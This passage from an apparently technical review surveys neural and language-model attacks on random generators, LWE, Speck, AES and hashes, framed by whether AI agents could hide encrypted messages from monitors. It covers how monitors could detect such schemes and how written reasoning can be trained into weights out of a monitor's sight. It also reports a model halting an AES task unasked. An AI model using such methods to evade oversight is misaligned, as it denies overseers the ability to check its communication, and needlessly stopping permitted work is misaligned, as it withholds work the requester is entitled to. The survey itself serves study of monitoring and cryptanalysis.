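| Mersenne Twister | 624 outputs | Every bit correct, given the three relevant words |
| PCG with 128-bit state | 64 outputs, the multiplier and up to 20,000 processor hours | Success only with states of up to 22 bits |

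*Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) recommends PCGs and xorshift-family generators for uses that need speed and good statistical properties but not cryptographic security. It attributes the weakness of pseudorandom generators to their finite memory, which forces the output to repeat and lets attackers deduce the state. But cryptographic generators also have finite memory, and they can be secure with a state of a few hundred bits.

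Passing statistical tests does not show that a generator is unpredictable either, because the tests only look for certain known patterns. Crespo, González-Villa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing the quality of Random Number Generators through Neural Networks* that linear congruential generators (LCGs) can pass NIST's statistical tests and still be unsuitable for cryptography.

Weak generators nevertheless end up in security systems. Fox-IT warns that programmers sometimes use the Mersenne Twister by mistake where they need a cryptographic generator. Boancă's *Pseudorandom Number Generators, Perfect Learning and Model Visualization with Neural Networks* says that small connected devices may use variants of linear feedback shift registers, which compute each new bit as the XOR of a few earlier ones. If AI agents hid messages with a generator of this kind and a monitor suspected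 it, the monitor could break the scheme with the conventional attack, without training anything.

### Attempts on cryptographic generators

Few researchers have trained networks on cryptographic generators, and their results are mostly negative or doubtful. Boancă's survey, *Exploring Patterns and Assessing the Security of Pseudorandom Number Generators*, covers work up to 2021. In a 2009 study, several learning methods predicted simple shift-register generators with over 90 percent accuracy, but they did no better than chance on the output of ciphers from eSTREAM, a European project to find new stream ciphers.

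The main positive report in Boancă's survey is a 2018 study by Fischer, who trained recurrent networks on generators that included arc4random and SHA1PRNG, both intended for security. Both showed weaknesses on several indicators, such as whether the network's average error was lower than expected and whether its predictions varied enough. This is a much weaker result than predicting their output, and a measured advantage over guessing on data from new seeds would be stronger evidence. The survey's text also lists a third generator, Linux's /dev/urandom, as vulnerable, but its summary table does not.

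Crespo and colleagues gave networks an easier task than prediction, which was to distinguish the output of various generators from that of HMAC-DRBG, a standard cryptographic generator that they treated as a model of ideal randomness. Even their largest networks could not distinguish HMAC-DRBG from a quantum device whose output the researchers had processed to remove bias. This is expected if HMAC-DRBG is secure, but the networks were small, so the result adds little to cryptographers' existing confidence in it.

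*Neural Stringology Based Cryptanalysis of EChaCha20* (2026) also sets a distinguishing task, for a variant of the ChaCha20 stream cipher. Any reliable advantage over guessing would reveal a flaw in the cipher.

### How a test can mislead

A generator's period can matter more than its type. In the LCG experiments, the models first learned the sequences whose period was shorter than their input, because they could copy what came one period earlier. They later learned the rule that works for longer periods. Tao and colleagues avoided this shortcut by testing only on sequences with the longest possible period. Boancă describes a 2018 experiment on LCGs in which a network did better than guessing up to a certain period and got worse beyond it.

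A new seed can produce numbers that the network already saw in training. If a, c and m are fixed and the LCG has its full period, every seed gives the same cycle from a different starting point. With a 16-bit state, the cycle has only 65,536 numbers, so a moderately large training set contains all of them. A test for such a small generator therefore needs new values of a and c. The Mersenne Twister's cycle is so long that sequences from two different seeds will almost certainly never overlap, so a new seed is a fair test.

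A study's reported accuracy also depends on whether it counts correct bits or completely correct numbers. Boancă reports that an early network for xorshift128 predicted more than 95 percent of bits correctly. If errors in different bits were independent, a network with 95 percent accuracy per bit would predict all 32 bits of a number correctly only about 19 percent of the time.

In *Hybrid RNN-CNN-based model for PRNG identification*, Proskurin, Okhrimenko and colleagues trained a network to identify which generator produced a block of ten numbers. It correctly identified 67 percent of the blocks from ChaCha20 and all of the blocks from Blum-Blum-Shub, a generator that is secure if factoring large numbers is hard. Taken at face value, these results mean the network broke two cryptographic generators.

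The published statistics point to a different explanation. For Blum-Blum-Shub, the entropy is 3.585 bits, the value for twelve equally common outputs, so the generator probably had tiny parameters and cycled through twelve numbers. Recognising that cycle does not require factoring. Three statistics for ChaCha20 match those for the Mersenne Twister to every printed digit. Two unrelated algorithms would hardly ever match this closely, so some of the data may have been mislabelled. The researchers also gave all the generators the same seeds and do not mention testing on new ones, so the network may have learned to recognise particular sequences.

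## How far networks get with lattice problems, ciphers and hash functions

Researchers have also trained networks on learning with errors (LWE), block ciphers and hash functions, which are harder targets that modern cryptography relies on. The networks succeed on weakened versions, in which the LWE secret is very sparse or the cipher or hash function has only a few rounds. No trained network has broken a current standard at full strength.

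### How a transformer comes to depend on an LWE secret

The secret in LWE is a list s of n whole numbers. Each sample consists of a random list a, also of n numbers, and a single number

b = a · s + e mod q

Here a · s means multiplying the matching entries of a and s and adding the products, and e is a small random error. The attacker sees many pairs (a, b) that share the same secret s.

Suppose n is 4, q is 17 and the secret is (0, 1, 0, 1). For a = (5, 9, 12, 3), the sum is 9 + 3 = 12, and an error of 1 makes b = 13. Adding 8 to the first entry of a doesn't change the sum, because the first entry of the secret is 0. Adding 8 to the second entry raises the sum to 20, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 17.

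Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *SALSA*, used this difference to recover a secret from a transformer they had trained to predict b from a. The network can beat chance only if its output responds to the entries of a where the secret is not 0, so the attack changes one entry of a at a time and compares the predictions. If the prediction hardly changes, the corresponding entry of the secret is probably 0. A guess at the whole secret is easy to check, because subtracting a · s from b leaves only small errors if the guess is right, and numbers spread over the whole range if it is wrong.

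SALSA doesn't need accurate predictions. It starts its comparisons once 30 percent of the network's predictions fall within a tenth of q of the right answer, compared with 20 percent for random guesses. As with parity, the loss stays flat for a long time, and the attack usually finds the secret soon after the loss starts to fall.

With q = 251, SALSA took 46 hours and about 5 million samples to recover secrets with three 1s among 128 entries. There are only 341,376 such secrets, so an ordinary computer could test them all. Wenger and colleagues claimed only to show that a transformer could be used for an attack, not that it would beat existing ones.

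### Why the secret has to be sparse

Without the "mod q", ordinary linear regression would recover the secret. The modulus makes the problem hard because the sum wraps around. In tests without errors, where the entries of the secret could be any number below q, SALSA's transformers learned some two-entry secrets when the modulus was small but failed on every longer secret.

In *SALSA VERDE*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2023) measured how often the sum can wrap around the modulus before their attack fails. For secrets they already knew, they calculated the share of training samples in which the sum stayed between −q/2 and q/2, so that the modulus had no effect. The attack succeeded when this share was above about 67 percent.

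That threshold explains why SALSA stopped at about three nonzero entries. If h is the number of 1s in the secret, the sum adds up h random numbers between −q/2 and q/2. Each has a standard deviation of q/√12, so the sum has a standard deviation of √h × q/√12. About 68 percent of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the middle, so the attack needs roughly

√h × q/√12 ≤ q/2

which gives h ≤ 3. If the entries of a were half as large, the limit would be 12, and in general shrinking them by a factor α raises it to 3/α².

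The gradient argument for parity leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the network has to output b as a point on a circle, with q as one full turn. If a is uniformly random, the labels for two different secrets are uncorrelated, just like two different parities. The signal can be as large as about 1 in 580 for secrets with 3 nonzero entries out of 128. For 10 out of 256, there are about 2.8 × 10^17 possible secrets, and the signal is at most about 1 in 530 million. The argument requires a to be uniformly random, so it no longer applies if the entries of a are made smaller.

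### Classical algorithms prepare the data

Most attacks on LWE rely on lattice reduction, a family of classical algorithms that look for combinations of samples whose entries nearly cancel. With q = 101, for example, subtracting a sample with a = (48, 39) from one with a = (50, 37) leaves (2, −2). Subtracting the two values of b as well gives a new sample for the same secret, though usually with a larger error.

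*SALSA PICANTE* (Li, Malhou and colleagues, 2023) added this step before training. The attack recombines only 4n samples into about 4 million reduced ones. It recovered secrets with 60 nonzero entries out of 350, far too many to find by brute force.

VERDE, the next version, could recover secrets with more nonzero entries when the lattice reduction ran longer. For secrets with 512 entries, a week of reduction shrank the spread of the entries of a to 52 percent of its original size, and the attack recovered secrets with up to 20 nonzero entries. After five weeks, the spread was down to 32 percent and the attack recovered secrets with up to 63 nonzero entries.

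*SALSA FRESCA* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) recovered sparse secrets with 1,024 entries, the smallest size that homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data) uses in practice for such secrets. It used faster lattice reduction and fed each number to the network as a point on a circle, which puts q − 1 next to 0.

Lattice reduction shrinks only some of the entries in each sample. Researchers call the positions it leaves almost unchanged "cruel" and the others "cool". Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, found that networks recovered only secrets with at most three nonzero entries in cruel positions, the same limit as for data without reduction.

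Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues raised that limit to eight in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (April 2026). They used up to 400 million different samples and showed many of them to the network repeatedly. In a test without lattice reduction, on secrets with 64 entries, a million samples used once were enough to find three nonzero entries. Finding six took 50 million samples used 20 times each. Repetition had also helped in Paren's parity experiments. Larger networks did not help, at least between 4 and 12 layers.

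In this version the network only ranks the cruel positions by how likely they are to be nonzero. The attack makes 15,000 guesses from that ranking, and for each guess, stepwise regression fills in the cool positions. It fits a linear model, finds the entry that contributes least, sets it to 0, and fits again without it. When the cruel entries were already known, a refined form of stepwise regression recovered 14 of 20 secrets with 60 nonzero entries, while ordinary regression recovered none.

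| Attack | Entries in the secret (n) | Size of modulus | Most nonzero entries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA (2022) | 128 | 8 bits | 3 |
| PICANTE (2023) | 350 | 32 bits | 60 |
| VERDE (2023) | 256 | 12 bits | 8 |
| VERDE (2023) | 256 | 20 bits | 33 |
| VERDE (2023) | 512 | 41 bits | 63 |
| FRESCA (2024) | 1,024 | 50 bits | 13 |
| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 256 | 12 bits | 14 |
| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 256 | 20 bits | 70 |
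| Alfarano and colleagues (2026) | 512 | 41 bits | 70, or 75 with simulated training data |

The table covers secrets made of 0s and 1s. A smaller modulus makes LWE harder, mainly because lattice reduction works less well. The highest figures are best cases. For secrets with 256 entries and a 20-bit modulus, Alfarano and colleagues expect their attack to recover 98 percent of those with 33 nonzero entries, but only 38 percent of those with 70. Preparing the data for all their experiments took about 42 million hours of processor time, or nearly 4,800 years on a single processor.

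Standard encryption uses denser secrets than these. The smallest version of ML-KEM, the NIST standard based on Kyber, has secrets with 512 entries, of which about 350 are nonzero on average. In the 2024 benchmark, the best result for a network at the same number of entries and the same modulus was recovering a secret with 9 nonzero entries, in one of ten attempts. The attacks matter more for homomorphic encryption, where some designers have proposed sparse secrets to save time.

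### Do networks beat classical attacks on LWE?

The SALSA researchers have compared their attacks mainly with the primal attack, which builds a lattice whose shortest vector reveals the secret. PICANTE took 70 hours on a problem that took the primal attack at least 230 hours on the same machines. In the 2024 benchmark, the primal attack recovered nothing in more than 1,100 hours.

However, the best method in that benchmark, an attack called Cool & Cruel, did not use a neural network. It starts with the same lattice reduction as SALSA, then tries every likely combination of cruel entries. On the problem modelled on Kyber, it recovered 11 nonzero entries, compared with the network's 9. It also needed far less reduced data, so it used 161 processors for the reduction instead of 3,216.

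Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2026), in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE*, argue that the benchmark set up the primal attack badly. It left out a well-known variant for sparse secrets, in which the attacker guesses that certain entries of the secret are 0, drops them and solves the smaller problem that remains. If 20 of 128 entries are nonzero, a random choice of 32 entries contains only zeros about once in 550 tries. Each try takes little computation, and this variant solved all ten test problems of that kind.

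On the benchmark's own problems, they used a related attack that also guesses a few of the nonzero entries. With 11 nonzero entries in the Kyber setting, it succeeded in five of six attempts and took at most six hours on a server with one GPU. Cool & Cruel had succeeded in two of ten attempts, using 256 GPUs and taking at least 28 hours. The single GPU was a much newer model, but that is far from enough to explain the gap.

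Karenin and colleagues did not run SALSA, but one benchmark problem allows a direct comparison. Its secret has 1,024 entries, 10 of them nonzero, and its modulus is 29 bits long. The network succeeded in one of ten attempts and used about 18,000 GPU-hours, while the tuned classical attack succeeded in all five attempts and used 43 GPU-hours.

They also conclude that Cool & Cruel is a version of a dual attack that Martin Albrecht published in 2017. A dual attack uses short combinations of samples to test whether data has LWE structure or is random. SALSA trains on the same short combinations, so its network appears to learn a similar test. *NoMod* (2025) supports the view that the transformer is not essential. It treats samples that wrapped around the modulus as corrupted data and recovers sparse secrets with a linear fit that tolerates them.

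Alfarano and colleagues nevertheless write that their 2026 attack outperforms methods without machine learning at comparable budgets. They compare their results with only one such method, Cool & Cruel, and don't mention the tuned primal attacks. The closest match between the two papers is for 512 entries and a 28-bit modulus, where the new network attack recovered 12 nonzero entries and the tuned classical attack recovered 25. The comparison isn't exact, because the classical problem had smaller errors and extra algebraic structure, but on the published evidence the classical attacks are still ahead.

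### Telling pairs of ciphertexts apart

Networks have compared better with classical methods on block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks by repeating a simple round many times. In 2019, the cryptographer Aron Gohr trained networks on Speck32/64, a small cipher with 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds.

Gohr's method builds on differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts two plaintexts that differ in a chosen way. After a few rounds, some differences between the two ciphertexts are much more common than others. His network had to tell whether a pair of ciphertexts came from plaintexts with the chosen difference or from unrelated ones. Half the pairs were of each kind, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

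He compared the network with a classical method that calculates how likely each of the 2^32 possible differences is.

| Rounds of Speck | Gohr's network | Classical calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% |

An attacker with many pairs can still use an accuracy of 51.4 percent. Ordinary training failed at eight rounds, so Gohr started from a network he had already trained on fewer rounds. A similar curriculum later helped Tao and Barkeshli train networks on larger generators.

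To recover a key, the attacker guesses the key bits for the last round, undoes that round and gives the result to the network. A correct guess exposes more of the pattern, so the network's scores rise. Gohr used this method to attack 11 of Speck's 22 rounds in about 2^38 steps, compared with about 2^46 for the best earlier attack. Researchers using similar networks reached 13 rounds in 2022. An attack without neural networks had reached 14 rounds in 2014, though it was only slightly faster than trying all the keys.

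The network's lead over guessing shrinks with each added round, from 43 percentage points at five rounds to 29 at six, 12 at seven and 1.4 at eight. The number of pairs needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of that lead, so an attacker needs about 70 times as many pairs at eight rounds as at seven. Adding nonzero entries to the secret has a similar effect in LWE, because the sum wraps around more often and hides the contribution of each entry.

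Gohr's method also requires pairs of plaintexts with a known relationship, encrypted with the same key. A monitor that only reads the messages between two AI agents would not normally have such pairs, so it could not use this kind of network to spot encrypted text, even if the agents used a cipher with too few rounds.

### What Gohr's network had learned

The network's small lead over the classical calculation puzzled cryptographers, because that calculation already used the full distribution of differences. Benamira, Gerault, Peyrin and Tan explained the lead in 2021, when they found that the network also used the differences one and two rounds before the end.

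Speck makes this possible because its last step combines one half of the block with a rotated copy of the other half's earlier value. This step doesn't use the key, so anyone can undo it and recover half of the block as it was one round earlier. The classical calculation used only the difference between the final ciphertexts, so it discarded this information.

Benamira and colleagues then built a distinguisher without a neural network that was about as accurate as Gohr's and equally efficient. The network had used information that the standard method missed, but cryptographers could explain and reproduce what it did with ordinary tools.

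Research since then has mostly extended the idea to other attacks and reduced the computation the networks need. According to *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026), later designs improved the accuracy on seven rounds of Speck by changing how the network receives its data or using newer architectures. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) lists versions of the idea for linear, integral and rotational attacks. These versions target small ciphers, usually with many rounds removed.

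*Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025), which reports one of the more substantial results, uses networks as a source of ideas for integral attacks. These attacks encrypt a structured set of plaintexts and look for regularities in the combined ciphertexts. The researchers restricted the kinds of pattern the network could detect so that they could interpret its results. They then extended their own search and found a pattern that survives 12 rounds of the cipher SKINNY-64-64, the longest known for that cipher. Using a seven-round pattern found by a network, they also recovered keys from a version of the cipher cut to 15 of its 32 rounds.

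### Learning a whole cipher from examples

Other researchers have tried to train a network to imitate a cipher under one fixed key, using only pairs of plaintext and ciphertext. A successful network could encrypt or decrypt new texts without the key. The attempts on full AES that Shamir described all failed, and networks have imitated other ciphers well only for a few rounds.

In 2019, Xiao, Hao and Yao proposed measuring a cipher's strength by how hard it is for a neural network to imitate. By that measure, Hitag2, a cipher used in older car keys, was weaker than DES reduced to three of its 16 rounds.

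The design of DES shows why the first few rounds are easy to learn. One round copies half of the 64-bit block unchanged. Each bit in the other half depends on only seven plaintext bits, so a network can learn it from a few examples. After two rounds, a bit can depend on as many as 35 plaintext bits, and after a few more rounds, on all 64.

Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues turned this into a general argument in 2021. They treated a cipher as a set of separate functions, one for each output bit, and asked what a network needs in order to learn each function from random examples. If a function has no simpler pattern to learn, the network has to see most of the combinations of the bits that the function depends on. They also estimated the resources a network would need to imitate two rounds of AES-128, which no network had done.

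In AES, each output byte depends on four input bytes after one full round, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. After two rounds it depends on all 16 input bytes, which allows 2^128. Someone who knows the design can instead work through the cipher byte by byte, as the hand-built AES networks do. A reasoning model can also learn the design by reading the specification and look for a weakness, but a network that sees only inputs and outputs doesn't have that knowledge.

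Shafran and colleagues proved that gradients can reveal as much as the raw data, but their method requires an attack that already works, so the proof does not change this conclusion.

A 2012 claim by Mohammed Alani contradicts this pattern. He reported that a network trained on only about 2,000 plaintext-ciphertext pairs could decrypt full DES without the key. Linear cryptanalysis, the best-known classical attack, needs about 2^43 pairs. Alani's result would be a major break if it held for new texts, but repeated text could also explain it. In its simplest mode, DES with a fixed key always encrypts the same block to the same ciphertext, so a network can memorise common blocks and recognise them in the test data.

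### Hash functions

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody should be able to work backwards from the string to a matching input. It usually has no key, so an attacker knows every step of the calculation.

In 2019, Sergij Goncharov trained networks to find inputs for given outputs of MD5, SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-3. He replaced each bit with a number between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent had a slope to follow. The networks only partly reversed versions with a few rounds, and he had also simplified some of those versions in other ways. The full functions have 24 to 80 rounds or steps.

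Classical methods have got much further, at least on the easier problem of finding two inputs with the same output. Researchers have found such collisions for the full MD5 and SHA-1 functions and, by 2024, for a version of SHA-256 reduced from 64 steps to 31.

Networks like Gohr's also work on hash functions with few rounds. Baksi, Breier and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network could distinguish the output of Gimli-Hash from random data after 8 of the 24 rounds of Gimli, its underlying permutation. In the same year, Flórez-Gutiérrez and colleagues used symmetries in Gimli's design to distinguish the full permutation from a random one without a neural network.

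## How worked steps, written rules and tools change the answer

The failures described so far occurred in networks that saw only inputs and outputs. A model can also train on the intermediate steps of a calculation, read a description of the function, or run a program that computes it. It then no longer has to infer the function from inputs and outputs alone, so the limits on learning that way no longer apply.

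### An eight-bit parity in seven small steps

Suppose the secret set contains eight positions of a 16-bit input, and the bits there are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. Adding them in pairs, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, gives 1, 0, 1 and 1. Adding those in pairs gives 1 and 0, and adding those two gives the parity, 1. This procedure computes the eight-bit parity using seven sums of two bits.

A learner given only the final label has to find the right set among 12,870 candidates. If it is also given the first intermediate result, it can start by finding which two of the 16 bits produce that result, and there are only 120 possible pairs.

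The difference grows quickly with size. A parity over 32 of 64 bits has about 1.8 × 10^18 possible secret sets, which limits the typical gradient signal to about 1 in 1.4 billion. The first two-bit sum has only 2,016 possible pairs, so its signal can be as large as 1 in 45. Even the last sum, which combines two values from among the 64 input bits and 30 earlier results, has only 4,371 possible pairs.

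*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem about a one-layer transformer. During training, the model receives the correct earlier steps each time it predicts the next one, a method called teacher forcing. If bits are written as +1 or −1, the gradient for a step depends on averages of the step's correct value multiplied by two earlier values. For the right pair, this product is +1 in every example, so the average is 1. For an unrelated pair, the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the average over 100,000 examples is typically about 0.003 away from zero.

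At the start of training, the model attends equally to all positions, which shrinks the signal by a factor of roughly d² for a d-bit input. The remaining signal is still much larger than the exponentially small signal for the whole parity. Kim and Suzuki proved that, for large enough d, a single gradient update using slightly more than d² examples is enough to learn any parity in their setting.

The design makes the task easier because a fixed part of the network already converts a pair of bits into their parity, so training only has to find which positions to combine. The theorem about learning without steps rules out learning in any feasible number of updates only when there are exponentially many examples and the errors in the gradients are as unhelpful as possible. With a realistic number of examples, it guarantees only that the number of updates needed grows as a small power of d. The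 case that networks can't feasibly learn large parities directly therefore depends mostly on the statistical query results.

In experiments with 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples, a model trained only on final answers made no progress on a parity of 32 bits. Another model was trained on the intermediate steps but had to compute each one from its own earlier output. Its steps improved, but its final answers did not, because early mistakes corrupted the later steps. Teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier steps during training, solved the problem. So did a filter that blocked each level of sums until the level below it produced useful results.

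Lintilhac and Shaikh give another reason why worked steps help. In the transformer they construct, one part of the network averages the secret bits and another part turns that average into a parity. With more bits, the correct output flips between 0 and 1 at more closely spaced values of the average, so a small error in the weights is more likely to produce the wrong output. Worked steps avoid this problem when each one combines only two bits.

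A model that learns parity with written steps may still depend on them. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained this way scored 100 percent on parities of 8 to 256 bits, but dropped to about 50 percent when the researchers erased the steps. Other models learned parity without writing steps in 15 of 18 runs when they were trained to predict running results along the way. Models trained to predict only the final answer did not learn it. Including intermediate targets in training therefore matters most, and written steps are one way to supply them.

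### Almost any function, given the right data

The same approach works far beyond parity. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies very simple models that choose each token by taking a weighted sum of the previous ones. A single weighted sum cannot compute the parity of two bits, a and b. But the model can first write a helper bit c, which is 1 only if a + b is at least 2, and then output 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1. When a and b are both 1, c is 1 and the total is 0, so the output is 0. When only one is 1, c is 0 and the total is 1, so the output is 1.

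A model that writes out its steps can use each token to compute one gate of a circuit, so a long enough text can carry out any efficient computation. Malach proved that for any function a computer can evaluate efficiently, there is a dataset of worked examples from which such a model efficiently learns to approximate the function.

Length complexity is the number of intermediate tokens used to compute a function. A parity over any subset of n bits needs only about log n such tokens. Using fewer steps can make each step harder to learn. If each step is a parity of k bits instead of two, the chain shrinks to about n/k steps, but the difficulty of learning each step with gradient methods grows exponentially with k.

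Malach's theorem applies to PRFs too, since anyone with the key can compute them efficiently. The proof that PRFs are unlearnable still holds, because it applies to learners that see only inputs and outputs. Malach's dataset has to include the intermediate steps of the calculation, and he acknowledges that such data may be expensive or impossible to get.

Only someone with a cipher's key can produce the worked steps, and those steps reveal the key. AES repeatedly XORs the block with part of the expanded key. Anyone who sees the block before and after one of these XORs can recover that part, which in AES-128 is enough to work out the whole key. Worked steps can therefore help someone who has the key train a model on the function, but an outsider who sees only ciphertexts can't get them.

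*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) studies answers produced by applying one simple random rule repeatedly. If learning parity with noise is hard, no efficient method can learn to predict the final answers from examples that leave out the intermediate steps, even though the rule is simple.

### Noisy parities

Steps can remain useful even when many of them are wrong. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, include a case study in which the chain adds one secret bit at a time to a running parity. Each step is wrong with probability η, and later steps build on the mistake. After k steps, the probability that the final answer is wrong is

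½ × (1 − (1 − 2η)^k)

With 50 secret bits and η = ¼, this probability differs from one half by less than one part in a quadrillion, so the final answer is practically a coin toss. But comparing each running parity with the previous one still gives the bit just added, with a 75 percent chance of being right. If the parity goes from 1 to 0, the new bit was probably 1.

A learner can find which position that bit came from by comparing the changes with every input position. In ±1 notation, the average product of the change and the input bit is 0.5 for the right position and 0 for all the others. With 1,000 examples, the sampling error is about 0.03, so the right position is obvious. The number of examples needed to find the whole secret set grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

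The researchers also trained four-layer transformers on noise-free chains for parities over 50, 75 and 90 of 100 bits, and all reached 100 percent accuracy. The number of examples needed hardly depended on the size of the secret set when every chain added the bits in the same order, but grew roughly in proportion to that size when each chain used a random order.

Joshi and colleagues show that mixing different styles of working can make data much harder to learn from. They describe two sources that give the same final answers but reach them by different steps. Either source alone is easy to learn from. But if the sources cover different inputs, and nobody can efficiently tell which source covers a given input, learning from the combined data can be as hard as learning a cryptographic function. The proof assumes either that certain lattice problems resist quantum attacks running in subexponential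 time, or that local pseudorandom generators exist.

### Moving the steps into the weights

When a model writes out its steps, a monitor can read them. Two papers from 2026 show how later training can remove the written steps while the model keeps its ability to do the task.

In *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a one-layer transformer first learns to compute a parity with all the intermediate steps written out. Training then removes the steps one at a time, starting with the earliest. For example, once the model can compute the parity of the first three secret bits in a single forward pass, it has to learn to do the same for the first four. Its current answer is wrong exactly when the fourth secret bit is 1, which makes that bit easy to find. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, after a feasible amount of training, the final model computes the whole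 parity correctly on every input in one pass. As in Kim and Suzuki's work, the part of the network that turns a sum into a parity is fixed in advance.

They also tested ordinary fully connected networks on a noisy parity over half of the input bits, with 10 percent of the labels flipped. Training without hints failed, but training succeeded when the input at first included partial parities as hints, which the researchers gradually removed. It also succeeded when they mixed examples with different numbers of hints from the start, so the hints did not have to disappear in a fixed order.

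Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, removed the written steps one level of the tree of sums at a time. For a parity over 16 of 30 bits, this took four stages. There are about 145 million possible secret sets of that size, but the four-layer transformer reached 100 percent accuracy without written steps. Each layer had learned to attend to the two correct values for every sum at its level. The design assigned one level to each layer in advance, so an ordinary transformer might not organise the calculation as neatly.

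Removing the written steps can make a model less reliable. Tsilivis and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to keep a running total modulo a small number for up to 25 steps. Many of the models still gave the right total after losing all their written steps, but they did much worse on inputs from a different distribution. That would be a serious problem for a cipher, which has to be exact on every input.

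Wider networks learned these calculations more easily than deeper ones, and a single layer could be enough. A network can split a long sum into parts and add them at the same time, so it does not need a separate layer for each step. The rounds of a cipher such as AES have no known shortcut of this kind.

Someone who wanted a network to compute a cipher in its forward pass could therefore try to train it on worked steps instead of setting the weights by hand. None of these experiments used a cipher, and computing AES takes hundreds of steps, while computing the parity of 16 bits takes 15. Still, an auditor can't rule out a keyed function just because gradient descent could not have found it from inputs and outputs alone. The auditor also needs to know whether the training data contained worked steps.

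The trainer may not have to write the steps. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model learns parity in increasingly difficult phases. After each phase, the model's internal representation becomes an extra input for the next. These intermediate results are lists of numbers, so a monitor that reads text could not follow them. Like the curricula that helped networks predict larger permuted generators, the method needs easier versions of the problem. An outsider who sees only a full-strength cipher does not have these easier versions.

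### Following a written rule

A model that has read the AES specification and knows the key only has to carry out the steps correctly.

Encrypting one 16-byte block with AES-128 takes about 680 operations on single bytes, counting the key expansion and treating each output byte of the mixing step as one operation. Almost any mistake ruins the result, because AES spreads every change across the whole block. If each operation goes wrong independently, the chance of a correct block is:

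| Errors per operation | Chance that the whole block is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 percent |

A 2,000-character text fills 125 blocks and would take about 60,000 operations. A model without tools would need to be extremely accurate or to correct its own mistakes.

Training on small steps can make a model much more accurate. Malach trained a simple network with 775 million parameters and no attention on multiplications written out step by step. It got 96.9 percent of the products of two four-digit numbers exactly right, while the reported figure for GPT-4, without such training, was 5.3 percent. That comparison dates from 2023 and doesn't show what current models can do. The cipher benchmarks described earlier don't show this either, because they withheld the key or let the models run code.

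### Running a program

A model with a code tool does not need to do the arithmetic itself. It can write a few lines of Python that call a standard cryptography library to run AES without errors, and an ordinary processor can encrypt millions of blocks per second. The network's depth, the gradient signal and the model's skill at arithmetic no longer matter, because the computation takes place outside the network.

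The agent still needs a key and permission to run code. The operator can restrict the tools, log the calls and inspect the programs, but can't do any of this for a calculation inside a forward pass. An agent that has the code but not the key can compute AES under keys it chooses, but like any other attacker, it can't predict the outputs under someone else's key unless it finds a weakness in the cipher.

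### Finding a flaw by reasoning

An agent can look for such a weakness by studying the design and earlier attacks, forming hypotheses and testing them on a computer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two new attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed this way. Each cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

One attack targeted HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard for resisting quantum computers. HAWK's security depends on a lattice problem. Earlier work had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but had left open whether anyone could find one. The model found a usable symmetry, which cut the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key of HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. According to The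 Hacker News (2026), the released program is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

Larger versions remain impractical to break. Anthropic describes the attack as halving HAWK's effective key size, but estimates for HAWK-512 show a smaller reduction. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts its security at no more than 108 bits, down from a target of 128, and cites a speculative estimate as low as 81.

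The work took about 60 hours. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers, Python and the mathematics program Sage. One copy dismissed the key idea too early, but another made it work. The person supervising them was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly helped with organisation.

The other attack is on a version of AES-128 with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. The best previous attack built a large table in advance and had to try 256 values for one unknown to use it. The model found a way to look up entries that does not depend on that unknown. The new lookup takes more work, but with other savings the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

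The attack does not affect full AES, and it is still far from practical because the attacker needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Collecting them at a trillion encryptions per second would take more than a trillion years.

In the first runs, the model stopped on the grounds that AES was too well studied to be worth attacking. The researcher had to keep prompting it to look for something new, but supplied no cryptographic ideas. Over the project, the model produced about a billion tokens. Checking the AES result took two researchers nearly a month, because nobody can run the attack to see whether it works. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, since the program either recovers a key or fails.

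Anthropic also reports a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour, whereas the best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models found a new key-recovery attack on the encryption scheme SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI.

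Tools appear to be important for difficult cryptanalysis. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that language models alone stall on it, and that they need close links to solvers and computing clusters to make sustained progress.

### Will language models break ordinary ciphers?

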